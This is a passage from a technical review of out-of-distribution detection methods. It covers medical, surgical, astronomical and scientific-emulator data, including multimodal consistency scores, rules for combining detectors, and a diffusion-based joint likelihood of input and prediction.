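| MIDOG | Recognise dividing cells in tissue slides | Two other scanners | Other cancers, in humans and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR | Name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
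| OASIS-3 | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain MRI | Another scanner, another type of MRI scan | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart or abdomen |

*OpenMIBOOD* scores images with changed appearance separately instead of counting them as in-distribution, since a hospital may need to know that a scanner has changed. The next table gives the average AUROC on the near-OOD sets and, from the paper's supplement, results for ImageNet photographs.

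| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.760 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.764 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.711 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.484 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.721 |

The scores rank differently on medical images than on photographs. Mahalanobis and Residual are among the best on the medical images and among the worst on ImageNet, while the output scores are close to chance on the medical images. ViM comes closest to working on both ImageNet and the medical images. SCALE, which adjusts the features before computing the energy, had the highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, 0.814, but averaged 0.597 on the medical benchmarks.

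On the surgical videos, energy, an output score, did worse than chance at detecting frames of robotic instruments, with an AUROC of only 0.144. The classifier assigned an average probability of 94% to the robotic instruments it labelled as graspers, compared with 79% for the in-distribution frames it gave that label, correctly or incorrectly. Its probabilities were high for these unfamiliar instruments because their features lay mostly near those of the grasper class.

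Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes, which may make their features more compact and distances more informative, but they don't establish the cause. The medical classifiers distinguish two to seven classes, compared with a thousand for ImageNet, and were trained on far fewer images. Any of these differences could contribute, so the medical results may not apply to a laboratory whose data has a thousand classes.

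A variant of Mahalanobis that combines distances from every layer of the network had the highest medical average, 0.961. However, its layer weights came from validation data that included OOD examples, and Gutbrod and colleagues caution that its results may be misleading. On tissue slides, it was much better at detecting a new scanner or staining procedure than a new disease, because early layers respond to colours and edges, which change with the equipment. Its AUROC was at least 0.989 when a new cancer came with a new scanner or staining procedure, but only 0.715 and 0.738 for the two cancers imaged with the same equipment and staining as the training data.

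Many of the other methods also had settings, which Gutbrod and colleagues tuned on held-out examples from the near-OOD datasets. A laboratory that doesn't know what it will encounter can't do this, so its results could be worse.

Nearly every score detected smoke poorly. With medium smoke, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.240, and even the all-layer variant reached only 0.457. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that smoke often appears away from the instruments, in areas that are of little use for classification. The way they split the videos may also contribute. Four of the five operations that supplied the smoky test frames also supplied training frames, while the clear test frames came from an operation that was not in the training data. Smoky frames from the familiar operations could therefore score as more typical than the clear frames.

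### The wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that these failures follow from what the scores measure. A feature score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, and an output score measures how uncertain the network's prediction is among the known labels. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, a network that separates spiral from elliptical galaxies may not use colour, in which case a spiral of a colour never seen in training will have ordinary features and a confident label.

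They demonstrated this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the task didn't require the network to tell them apart.

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each OOD set, using ImageNet features labelled as in-distribution and features from the OOD set labelled as OOD. They then tested it on held-out examples. Training on examples from the OOD set gave this "oracle" an unfair advantage, but it still could not clearly separate ImageNet from difficult sets, such as images of classes outside ImageNet's thousand. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as the least that any feature score could achieve.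 This is an approximation, because Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can draw curved boundaries that a linear classifier cannot. The error fell slowly as networks got larger, and was still above 5% for the largest one they tried, which had learned from internet-scale data.

Even when the features contain the difference, a detector has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and kept the number of them, between 32 and 256, that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a user without OOD examples can't know which to keep. ViM and other refinements use directions chosen from ID data alone, but they offered little or no improvement over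 plain Mahalanobis on vision transformers, a common type of image network.

Describing the training features more accurately can even make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to the ImageNet features got worse, but detection of unseen classes improved at every step.

Output scores do not reliably separate uncertainty about which known label fits from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar input. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of unseen classes, the AUROC of output scores fell to about 0.6. Output scores also miss many OOD inputs. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so thresholds that accepted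 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepted about two thirds of OOD inputs.

### Detecting errors instead

Defenders of these scores can reply that users often care more about whether a prediction is right than where the input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. It separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. If the aim is to catch errors, flagging a photograph with several plausible labels is sensible even though it is in-distribution, and accepting a slightly blurred image that the network classifies correctly is not a failure.

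The reply works less well for new classes. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks mislabels every dog, so accepting a confidently labelled dog is a failure whether the aim is to detect errors or OOD inputs. A scientific example is an unseen disease with features like those of a known one. The reply therefore addresses the complaint about ambiguous familiar inputs, but not the one about features the network never learned.

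Li and colleagues consider adding an "anything else" class so that the network learns directly to separate familiar inputs from others. In their test, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines was trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class is thus reasonable for catching known instrument faults but poor at catching unexpected inputs. Training a network instead to give low-confidence predictions on outliers reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

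The later *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a related problem. Standard detectors typically fail to distinguish corrupted images from new classes, although a user might discard the corrupted images and retrain on the new classes. Output scores are still used, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes both softmax and energy in its tests of detectors on images of plant diseases. It notes that energy can replace softmax without retraining, which is a good reason to try these scores first, though the critique still applies.

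### Networks that predict numbers

A network that estimates a star's temperature from its spectrum has no classes, so it doesn't produce the class logits that the softmax, energy and ViM scores need. The nearest-neighbour and Residual scores work unchanged because they don't use labels. The Mahalanobis score can use one mean for all the training features, or a separate mean for each temperature range.

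Li and colleagues tested only classifiers, but their argument about features should also apply to a network that predicts a star's temperature. Suppose its last layer computes the temperature as 1,000 times the first feature and ignores the second, which is close to 0 for every training star. An input with features of 6 and 3 gets an ordinary temperature of 6,000 K, but a feature score can flag it because its second feature is far from 0. If the network had never learned the second feature, the score could not detect this difference. A network trained to predict a single number may be less likely to learn such extra features than one trained to separate a thousand classes. Pre-training on a wider task could help, since Li and colleagues found that diverse pre-training generally improved detection.

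Some regression networks also predict an error bar, but using it to detect unfamiliar inputs confuses noise with unfamiliarity, just as using class probabilities does. A noisy spectrum of an ordinary star should get a wide error bar, while an unfamiliar object with a clean spectrum may get a narrow one.

Another option is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs are just as possible as before. They tested this by training a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of a network trained on ImageNet, and detection got worse as they added training data. This matters for laboratories that train on simulations, because they can generate as many examples as they like. However, the test varied only the linear layer, whose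 parameters are largely determined by enough data. Full networks trained separately may still disagree about inputs unlike any in the training data, no matter how many ordinary examples they were trained on.

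## Scoring the combined input

A joint detector scores the combination of inputs, so it can flag values that look normal separately but don't belong together. For example, separate detectors for age and height would both accept a patient record that gives an age of four and a height of 185 cm, though no four-year-old is that tall. Paired scientific measurements can fail in the same way. *SpecCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined data on stars from several catalogues, treating two entries as the same star if their positions agreed to within 3 arcseconds. In a crowded field, such a rule could give a star its neighbour's measurements, which would look normal by themselves.

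### The term that separate detectors miss

Let a and b be the measurements of one object in two data types, such as its image and its spectrum. Let p(a,b) be the density of the pair, and p(a) and p(b) the densities of each data type alone. Multiplying and dividing p(a,b) by p(a)p(b) and taking logs gives

log p(a,b) = log p(a) + log p(b) + log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Separate density detectors can measure log p(a) and log p(b), but not the last term, which describes the dependence between the data types. This term compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It is zero if the data types are independent, positive for pairs that belong together and very negative for pairs that almost never occur together. Its average over ID pairs is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one data type reduces uncertainty about the other.

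Like the likelihood ratio, the dependence term stays the same when either data type is recorded on a different scale, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to densities does not apply to it.

For a worked example, take a star's brightness in two neighbouring filters. Standardise both measurements to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they follow a Gaussian with correlation ρ = 0.95. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is

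D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

At (2, 2), D² is (4 − 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 4.1, so D is about 2.0. At (2, −2), D² is (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 160, so D is about 12.6. Separate detectors give the two stars identical scores because each measurement is two standard deviations from its mean at both points. The dependence term is 3.1 at (2, 2) and −74.8 at (2, −2).

The gain from a joint score depends on how closely the data types are related. With a correlation of 0.3, the distances are 2.5 and 3.4, so the star at (2, −2) is only slightly odd.

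The detector also has to learn which combinations are impossible, and a combination's absence from the training data is weak evidence that it can't occur. If a genuine combination occurs in one object in 20,000, a training set of 10,000 objects has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A joint detector may then flag the first genuine example as a mismatch.

### How a joint score can hide a fault

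Suppose a joint detector adds up the squares of 501 independent standardised features. For ID inputs, the sum has a mean of 501 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 501), or 31.7. If a fault pushes one feature to six standard deviations while the other 500 stay ordinary, that feature contributes 36 instead of its average of 1. The sum rises by 35, which is only about 1.1 standard deviations. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the joint detector catches about 28% of such faults. A detector on the faulty feature alone would catch them all, since an ordinary value is that extreme only about once in 500 million draws.

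The same thing can happen between data types of very different sizes. The log density of a random draw from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is 39 for an image with 3,072 values and 1.6 for a table with five columns. A fault that lowers the table's log density by 10 is obvious in the table's own score but falls within the normal variation of the sum. Real pixels are correlated, which changes the numbers, but variation in a large data type can still hide a fault in a small one.

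Adding up features works better when a fault affects many of them slightly. If a calibration error shifts each of 500 features by half a standard deviation, the expected sum of squares rises by 125, about four times the sum's own standard deviation, although hardly any single feature looks unusual. A laboratory that expects both concentrated and widespread faults therefore has reason to use a joint score alongside the separate ones.

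### Rules for combining detectors

A user with several detectors needs a rule for when to flag an input. Suppose an image detector and a spectrum detector each have a false alarm rate of 5%, and their false alarms are independent. Flagging an input if either detector fires gives a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Flagging only if both fire gives 0.05² = 0.25%, but this rule misses most faults that affect only one data type. If a fault appears only in the image and the image detector catches 80% of cases, the spectrum detector fires on 5% of those by chance, so the rule catches 4% of all cases.

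The Bonferroni correction keeps the either-one rule but divides the permitted false alarm rate among the detectors. With two detectors and a target of 5%, each gets a threshold that flags 2.5% of ID inputs. The combined rate is then at most 5%, regardless of how the detectors are related. The stricter thresholds make each detector less sensitive, and more so as detectors are added. With ten, each could flag only 0.5% of ID inputs.

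Fisher's method adds up weak evidence. It needs a p-value from each detector, the probability that an ID input would score at least as abnormally, which the user can estimate from held-out ID data, as conformal methods do. For m detectors, the statistic is

X = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ)

If the detectors are independent on ID inputs, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For two detectors, the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q), where q is the product of the two p-values. The table applies each rule to four invented objects. The first two rules use a 5% threshold for each detector, and the others use a 5% overall target.

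| p-values (image, spectrum) | Either fires | Both fire | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.06 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag (0.024) |
| 0.04, 0.04 | Flag | Flag | Accept | Flag (0.012) |
| 0.04, 0.90 | Flag | Accept | Accept | Accept (0.156) |
| 0.02, 0.90 | Flag | Accept | Flag | Accept (0.090) |

Fisher's method suits objects that are slightly odd in every data type, while Bonferroni suits objects that are very odd in one. But Fisher's method assumes that the scores are independent, and in practice they often aren't. A faint galaxy, for instance, has both a noisy image and a noisy spectrum, so both scores tend to be high. If both detectors always gave the same p-value, Fisher's method would count the same evidence twice, and its nominal 5% false alarm rate would become 9.3%. The user can correct for this by computing Fisher's statistic X on held-out ID pairs and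 setting the threshold at its 95th percentile.

None of these rules recovers the dependence term. The stars at (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same two p-values, so any rule that uses only those p-values treats both stars alike. Detecting the mismatch requires another score that measures whether the data types agree.

### Scoring the agreement between data types

Contrastive training, the method used to train CLIP to match pictures with captions, provides one such score. Each data type has its own encoder, and both encoders produce vectors of the same length. Training increases the similarity between vectors of the same object and decreases it between vectors of different objects. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After training, a low similarity suggests that the two measurements don't belong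 together.

Nguyen, Feder and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multimodal Approach to Star–Galaxy Separation* that minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information, which is the average of the decomposition's dependence term. The similarity can therefore serve as a rough stand-in for that term. It is a poor indicator of whether a or b is rare, so a matching image and spectrum of an unknown kind of object may score well.

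Zhao and colleagues aligned two kinds of stellar spectra in this way, using 820,568 pairs from LAMOST, a survey telescope in China, and the Gaia space telescope. On 50,000 held-out pairs, the average similarity was about 0.78, compared with 0.05 when the encoders were trained separately. Both figures are for correctly matched pairs, so they show that the alignment worked but not how well the score would detect mismatched pairs. Detection also depends on how similar mismatched pairs look, and swapping the spectra of two stars of the same type could have little effect on the score.

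Alignment can also discard information that only one data type records. Zhao and colleagues estimated how fast stars move towards or away from Earth, which can be measured from the fine lines in LAMOST spectra. The typical error rose from 5.3 km/s with the original LAMOST embedding to 6.8 km/s with the aligned one. They suggest that the two telescopes' slightly different observing times may have contributed. The error returned to 5.3 km/s in a version that reserved part of the embedding for information the instruments don't share. But a similarity score uses only the shared part, so faults in the unshared information need a separate detector.

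Cross-prediction compares the measurements themselves. A network predicts b from a, and the score is the prediction error divided by its typical size. In the example of the two filters, the best prediction of b is 0.95a, with a typical error of 0.31. For a = 2, the prediction is 1.9, so the star at (2, 2) is off by 0.1, or 0.3 typical errors, and the star at (2, −2) is off by 3.9, or 12.5 typical errors. If the network predicts a full distribution for b, the score becomes −log p(b|a). Since log p(b|a) equals log p(b) plus the dependence term, an unusual b and a mismatch between a and b can both raise this score.

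Zhao and colleagues propose using cross-prediction error to detect anomalies. Their networks predicted Gaia spectra from LAMOST spectra and the reverse. The predictions were good for most stars but poor for some, particularly from LAMOST to Gaia. Possible causes include dust that the model had not learned to handle, two stars blended into one, and other anomalies. The LAMOST input covered only 400–560 nm and the Gaia spectra 336–1,021 nm, so the network had to predict red light from blue. A cool companion star that shines mainly in the red could therefore make the prediction wrong while barely changing the input. Zhao and colleagues left systematic testing to future work, so the score has no measured detection rate.

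One could also compare the predictions from each data type, such as two estimates of a star's temperature, but this finds only disagreements that affect the predicted quantity.

### Outliers in one data type or several

*AstroM3* (Rizhko and Bloom, 2024) aligns the light curve (brightness over time), the spectrum and a table of 34 other properties for 21,440 variable stars. It proposes two rules for finding outliers. The first applies to stars with a catalogue class. The user averages the embeddings in each class to find its centre, then flags stars whose cosine distance from that centre exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for the class. The user can also apply this rule to each data type separately and keep only the stars that are outliers in more than one. The second rule finds objects that belong to no known class. The user runs DBSCAN, which groups points with many close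 neighbours, on all the embeddings and flags points outside the main groups.

A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of the stars by construction, or 214 of 21,440 for each data type. If the three data types were independent, about 637 stars would be outliers in at least one and only about 6 in two or more. The actual overlap would probably be larger, because training pushed the embeddings to agree. Flagging only stars that are outliers in two or more data types gives an astronomer looking for unusual stars a shorter list, but it misses a star whose only problem is a damaged spectrum.

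Rizhko and Bloom don't report detection rates for these rules. They ran DBSCAN on each class in a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and inspected the stars outside the main group. Most had either a wrong catalogue label or a correct label and unusual features. For example, the catalogue listed AC CMi, a known pair of stars that eclipse each other, as a pulsating star.

They also searched for stars that look alike in one data type and different in another. Starting from one star, they took the ten with the most similar light curves and picked the one whose spectrum differed most. Its similarity to the original star was 0.77 for the light curve but only 0.14 for the spectrum. The catalogue had the wrong class and period for the star they picked. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows how a disagreement between data types can expose a catalogue error.

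New classes may be harder to find. When Rizhko and Bloom added types of star they had left out of training, most landed in or near the clusters of related types. For instance, stars that pulsate in two modes at once fell inside the cluster of a common single-mode type. This clustering helps in guessing what an unknown star is, but a rule that flags only objects outside the main clusters would probably miss many stars of new types.

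### Training a detector on several kinds of fault

*A General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents WOOD, a detector for images paired with written descriptions. It targets three kinds of OOD pair. Misaligned pairs combine an image with a description from another category, new-domain pairs come from a different dataset, and noisy pairs have blurred or whitened patches in the image. Duong and colleagues replaced 1% of the training data with labelled examples of each kind, leaving 97% in-distribution.

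WOOD has a contrastive part and a classifier. The contrastive part fine-tunes CLIP's encoders with a margin, usually 0.2. Its loss is zero once the similarity of a correct pair exceeds that of the wrong pairings by at least the margin. The contrastive part also pushes the similarities of OOD images below the margin. The classifier weights the image and text features by how informative they are for each input and estimates whether the pair is ID.

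The contrastive part turns the similarity s into a probability, P_cl = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/0.1)). With the classifier's probability P_bc, the final score is

P_ood = 1 − P_bc P_cl

For example, if the classifier outputs 0.9, a similarity of 0.3 gives a score of 0.14 and a similarity of −0.1 gives 0.76. The pair passes only if the classifier and the similarity both indicate that it is ID, so the product is a soft version of flagging the pair when either detector flags it.

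Duong and colleagues tested WOOD on bird photographs, chest X-rays with their reports, and everyday photographs with captions. They also removed each part in turn. The table gives the FPR95 for each kind of OOD pair.

| Data | Detector | Misaligned | New domain | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Contrastive part only | 31.7% | 40.1% | 94.7% |
| Birds | Classifier only | 93.3% | 7.3% | 33.8% |
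| Birds | Both | 28.5% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Contrastive part only | 51.5% | 48.5% | 94.5% |
| Chest X-rays | Classifier only | 85.9% | 3.4% | 95.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Both | 37.7% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Everyday photographs | Contrastive part only | 1.6% | 27.1% | 94.0% |
| Everyday photographs | Classifier only | 80.9% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Everyday photographs | Both | 1.1% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

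The contrastive part accounts for most of the detection of misaligned pairs but contributes almost nothing on noisy ones. A blurred image of a bird still matches its description, so the dependence between image and text hardly changes. The classifier receives both sets of features and was trained on examples of misaligned pairs, yet it misses most of them, so giving a network all the data types is evidently not enough for it to detect when they disagree.

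On X-rays, each part alone accepts about 95% of noisy pairs, but together they accept 8%. Multiplying two scores that individually carry so little information is unlikely to explain this drop, so training the parts together probably produced better features. The feature weighting also helped, since removing it raised the overall FPR95 on X-rays from 15% to 37%.

Misaligned pairs remain the hardest for the full detector to catch in the bird and X-ray datasets. Duong and colleagues explain that the descriptions in these datasets are much alike, whereas everyday photographs show things that are easy to tell apart, such as people and cats. About 38% of mismatched X-rays and reports still pass, which is too many for a hospital that wants to catch reports filed under the wrong patient. The test swapped descriptions only between categories, so swaps between patients with similar findings could be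 even harder to detect.

Eight other CLIP-based detectors had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.50 on misaligned bird pairs. Most compare the image with class names rather than with the description paired with it, so they were unlikely to detect a swap. WOOD also had the advantage of training on the same three kinds of fault that appeared in the test. Its results show that a small number of examples is enough to learn known faults, but not how it would handle an unexpected one.

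A consistency score can also do harm when mismatches are absent. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *'No' Matters*, studied photographs paired with long conversations about them. Their score, where low values mean OOD, is

g = s^γ (α s_I + (1 − α) s_T)

Here, s is the similarity between the photograph and the conversation, and s_I and s_T measure how well the photograph and the conversation, respectively, fit the known labels. The setting α divides the weight between s_I and s_T, and γ controls how strongly s affects the score. Matched pairs mostly had similarities around 0.25 and mismatched pairs around 0.15, so even typical values were close.

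When the OOD pairs included mismatches, the full score had an average FPR95 of 58.8%, compared with 62.1% for the photograph alone and 69.8% for the conversation alone. These averages cover six ways of computing the label scores, each using the best-fitting label. When Gao and colleagues removed the mismatched pairs, leaving only matched pairs with an unseen label, the full score averaged 58.1%, worse than the photograph alone at 52.4%. Dropping the similarity factor by setting γ to 0 lowered the full score's average to 48.5%. A matched pair with an unseen label can still have a high similarity, which raises its score and makes it look in-distribution.

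Giving the similarity its own threshold would avoid this, since a high similarity could no longer offset an unfamiliar label. With a Bonferroni correction across the image, text and similarity detectors, each would have a false alarm rate of 1.7%, for a total of 5%.

### When a data type is missing

Many objects lack one of the data types. Rizhko and Bloom started from two catalogues with 687,695 and 378,861 variable stars but found only 41,204 matching spectra. They kept the 21,440 stars that had complete data and belonged to the ten most common classes. If bright stars are more likely to have spectra, a detector trained on this selection may treat faint stars as abnormal because its training data contained few of them.

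After training, *AstroM3* can classify objects with missing data types by averaging the embeddings of the types available. Its average classification accuracy was 93.1% with all three types, 88.8% with the light curve alone and 61.6% with the spectrum alone. Training required all three types, and Rizhko and Bloom identify training with missing types as a next step.

Their test measured classification. Outlier detection has an additional problem, because an average of three embeddings varies less than a single embedding. If the three varied independently and equally, a single embedding would scatter 1.7 times as widely around the class centre as their average. A threshold set on stars with all three data types would then flag too many stars with only one, so each combination of available types needs its own threshold.

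If b is missing, a density model can in principle still score the input, because summing p(a,b) over all possible values of b leaves p(a), the score for a alone. For a Gaussian, this means deleting the rows and columns that belong to b. Fisher's method is as easy to adapt, by combining only the available p-values and reducing the degrees of freedom to match.

Consistency scores need at least two data types. If an object has only one, predicting the missing one doesn't help, because a spectrum predicted from an image will agree with that image even if the real spectrum would not have. The user should record an object with only one data type as unchecked rather than as consistent.

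### When correct pairs disagree

Even correctly paired measurements don't have identical embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues aligned images from the DESI Legacy Surveys with simulated spectra for SPHEREx, a space telescope that measures brightness in 102 bands, and mapped each set of embeddings in two dimensions. About 11% of the galaxies lay in a faint region of the spectrum map that extended into the area dominated by faint stars, compared with only about 2% in the corresponding part of the image map. Some bright galaxies were also closer to bright stars on the spectrum map than on the image map.

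Such maps distort distances, so they show that the embeddings differ but not how much the similarity falls. The spectra were also simulated, and real ones may behave differently. Still, a single similarity threshold could flag many correctly paired faint galaxies, and could cause the same problem in anomaly searches of larger surveys such as Euclid and DESI. Comparing each pair with correct pairs of similar brightness would reduce these false alarms if the training data contain enough faint objects.

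Some disagreement arises because the object itself changes between observations, as a variable star can. Both measurements are then correct but describe different moments. Data types also record different properties. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a spectrum doesn't directly encode a galaxy's shape, so alignment cannot make the spectrum encoder represent it. If an image shows a distorted galaxy but the spectrum is ordinary, a consistency score may have no shape information from the spectrum to compare with the image, and the image detector has to catch the distortion by itself.

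## Scoring the input together with the model's prediction

To judge whether an emulator's prediction can be trusted, Raonić and colleagues score the input x together with the prediction y_pred. Their score is the density p(x, y_pred), estimated from true pairs of inputs and outputs. They call it a joint likelihood, where "joint" refers to an input and its output rather than to several data types measured on one object. Including y_pred makes the score depend on what the model predicted, but it adds no new measurement because the model computes y_pred from x.

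The method is mainly for models that predict numbers or fields. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for materials data, states that OOD detection is far less explored in scientific machine learning than in computer vision, partly because scientific models are often trained for regression.

### What the prediction adds

The log density splits into two terms:

log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

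The first term measures how common the input is, and the second measures how plausible the prediction is for that input. The second term is low if the prediction looks wrong or if the possible outputs are so spread out that none of them is likely.

Raonić and colleagues illustrate each term with a small network that learns a curve. In one test, the training data had ten times as many positive inputs as negative ones, and the network's errors were 3 to 10 times smaller on the positive side. Input density alone can be enough to detect this weakness. In the other, the inputs were spread evenly between −1 and 1, but the curve was smooth for negative inputs and oscillated rapidly for positive ones. The network fitted the smooth part and returned roughly the average value for the rest. Input density is the same on both sides, so it cannot be used to detect this problem.

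A diffusion model trained on the same points concentrated its probability near the curve where the curve was smooth, but spread it over almost the whole range of outputs where the curve oscillated. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is spread evenly over a band 0.02 wide on the left, where the curve is smooth, and over the full range from −1 to 1 on the right, where it oscillates. The input density is 0.5 everywhere, so the joint density is 0.5 × 50 = 25 on the left and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the right. The log scores are 3.2 and −1.4.

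The true curve has only one output for each input, so a perfect density model would put all its probability on the curve on both sides. The scores differ because the diffusion model, like the predicting network, failed to learn the oscillations. In such cases the method relies on both networks doing poorly on the same inputs, which is plausible when they learn from the same data but not guaranteed.

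### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the regression model to predict outputs from inputs.
2. Train a diffusion model on the true pairs, treating each pair as a single object z = (x, y). This step does not use the regression model.
3. For a new input x, compute the prediction y_pred.
4. Use the diffusion model to compute log p(x, y_pred).
5. Flag the input if this score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of a few training scores.

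Step 4 follows a deterministic path from the data to Gaussian noise, given by the probability-flow equation:

dz/dt = −½ σₜ² s(z, t)

Here, s is the learned gradient of the log density at time t, and σₜ is the noise level. The path starts at z(0) = (x, y_pred) and ends at a point z(T) in the noise, where the density is known. The density at the start is then

log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) − ∫₀ᵀ ½ σₜ² ∇·s(z(t), t) dt

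The integral has the same role as the stretching term in a normalising flow. Raonić and colleagues estimated the divergence ∇·s with 32 random vectors, which took 0.21 seconds per input. Using two vectors took 0.02 seconds and gave almost the same AUROC.

If the user has true outputs for about 64 test inputs, they can also estimate the model's error from the score. Raonić and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating the error to the score. For one wave with an error of 0.227, the curve gave an estimate of 0.21 ± 0.02. The margin is the 75th percentile of the deviations from the curve, so about a quarter of errors fall outside it, some by a lot. For one fluid flow with an error of 0.451, the estimate was 0.578 ± 0.022. The fit also requires true solutions for inputs like those the model will receive, which are not available for an unexpected kind of input.

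### How far the error bound reaches

Raonić and colleagues motivate the score with an upper bound on the error. Let ε be the average prediction error over the training distribution, and α a number between 0 and 1. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε^(1−α) of draws from the training distribution have an error above ε^α. If ε is 0.0001 and α is 0.5, at least 99% of draws have an error of at most 0.01.

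The next step assumes that the density p(x, y) never exceeds 1. Dividing by it then gives ℓ ≤ ε^α / p(x, y) for the same draws. Finally, they assume that the log density changes smoothly with the output, which lets them replace the true y with the prediction. Taking logs gives

log ℓ ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y_pred) + a small term

A higher density thus means a smaller upper bound on the error. However, this bound holds with high probability only for inputs drawn from the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for the out-of-distribution inputs that a detector is meant to catch.

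The assumption about the density is also doubtful, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, values spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 have a density of 100. If the density can reach M, the same argument only limits the share of exceptions to M ε^(1−α). With M = 100 in the example above, that limit is 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee. The paper's own log-likelihoods are often positive, such as 19.78 for one wave, which corresponds to a density above 1. When a solver gives exactly one output for each input, the true pairs lie on a surface and have no ordinary density.

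Even if the density never exceeded 1, the bound would be little evidence that the score tracks the error. Markov's inequality already limits the error to 0.01 for 99% of draws, whatever their density. Dividing 0.01 by a density below 1 only loosens that limit, for example to 0.1 at a density of 0.1. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and say that users need to check it empirically, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

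### Waves, flows, humidity and brain scans

These experiments test whether the score detects large errors, whatever distribution the input came from. An error usually counts as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors on the training examples used to set the threshold. AUROC here measures how well the score separates large errors from small ones.

The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of all test inputs that the detector accepts despite a large error. This report calls such inputs misses rather than false alarms. The definition of a false positive comes from the supplement, since the main text labels the outcomes inconsistently.

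The table compares the joint likelihood with other scores from the same diffusion model of input–output pairs, such as how sharply the path to noise bends or how large the gradient s is along it.

| Task | AUROC, joint likelihood | AUROC, best other joint score | Accepted despite a large error (share of all inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.936 | 0.946 | 4.0% |
| Fluid flows, one training family | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
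| Fluid flows, mixed training set | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.9% |
| Humidity | 0.992 | 0.998 | 3.4% |
| Brain tumours | 0.808 | 0.808 | 7.7% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.927 | 3.3% |

The likelihood's higher average comes almost entirely from the mixed set of flows. Without that set, the likelihood averages 0.934 and the best other score averages 0.931. The last column also makes misses look rarer than they are among inputs with large errors. Calculations from the paper's other error rates suggest that the detector accepted about 13% of the waves and about 25% of the brain scans that had large errors.

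For the waves, the regression model learned from only 1,000 examples. Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1 standard deviation below the median reduced the share of all inputs accepted despite a large error from 4.0% to 1.9%, but raised the share flagged despite a small error from 10.5% to 15.4%. The same diffusion model also worked with three other regression networks. Within each network, lower scores went with larger errors, but one network had both higher scores and larger errors than two of the others. Users therefore can't choose the most accurate network by comparing scores.

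The fluid experiments used six families of starting flows that evolve under the Navier–Stokes equations. In the mixed experiment, the networks trained on three families, built from sine waves, Gaussian vortices and shear layers. The detector flagged the sine flows, which are chaotic and which the regression model predicted badly even after training on them. It accepted two families that were absent from training but that the model predicted well. These decisions are correct for a user who wants to know which predictions to trust, although a detector of distribution shift would ideally accept the sine flows and flag the two unseen families.

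Input density alone failed on the same flows. The sine flows had the highest log p(x) of all six families despite their large errors. A detector based on log p(x) classified only 40.4% of inputs correctly, compared with 94.7% for the joint likelihood. Adding the prediction also raised the accuracy of the other diffusion scores from about 49% to 79%. This is good evidence that the prediction matters regardless of the scoring formula, but Raonić and colleagues report this comparison only for the mixed flows.

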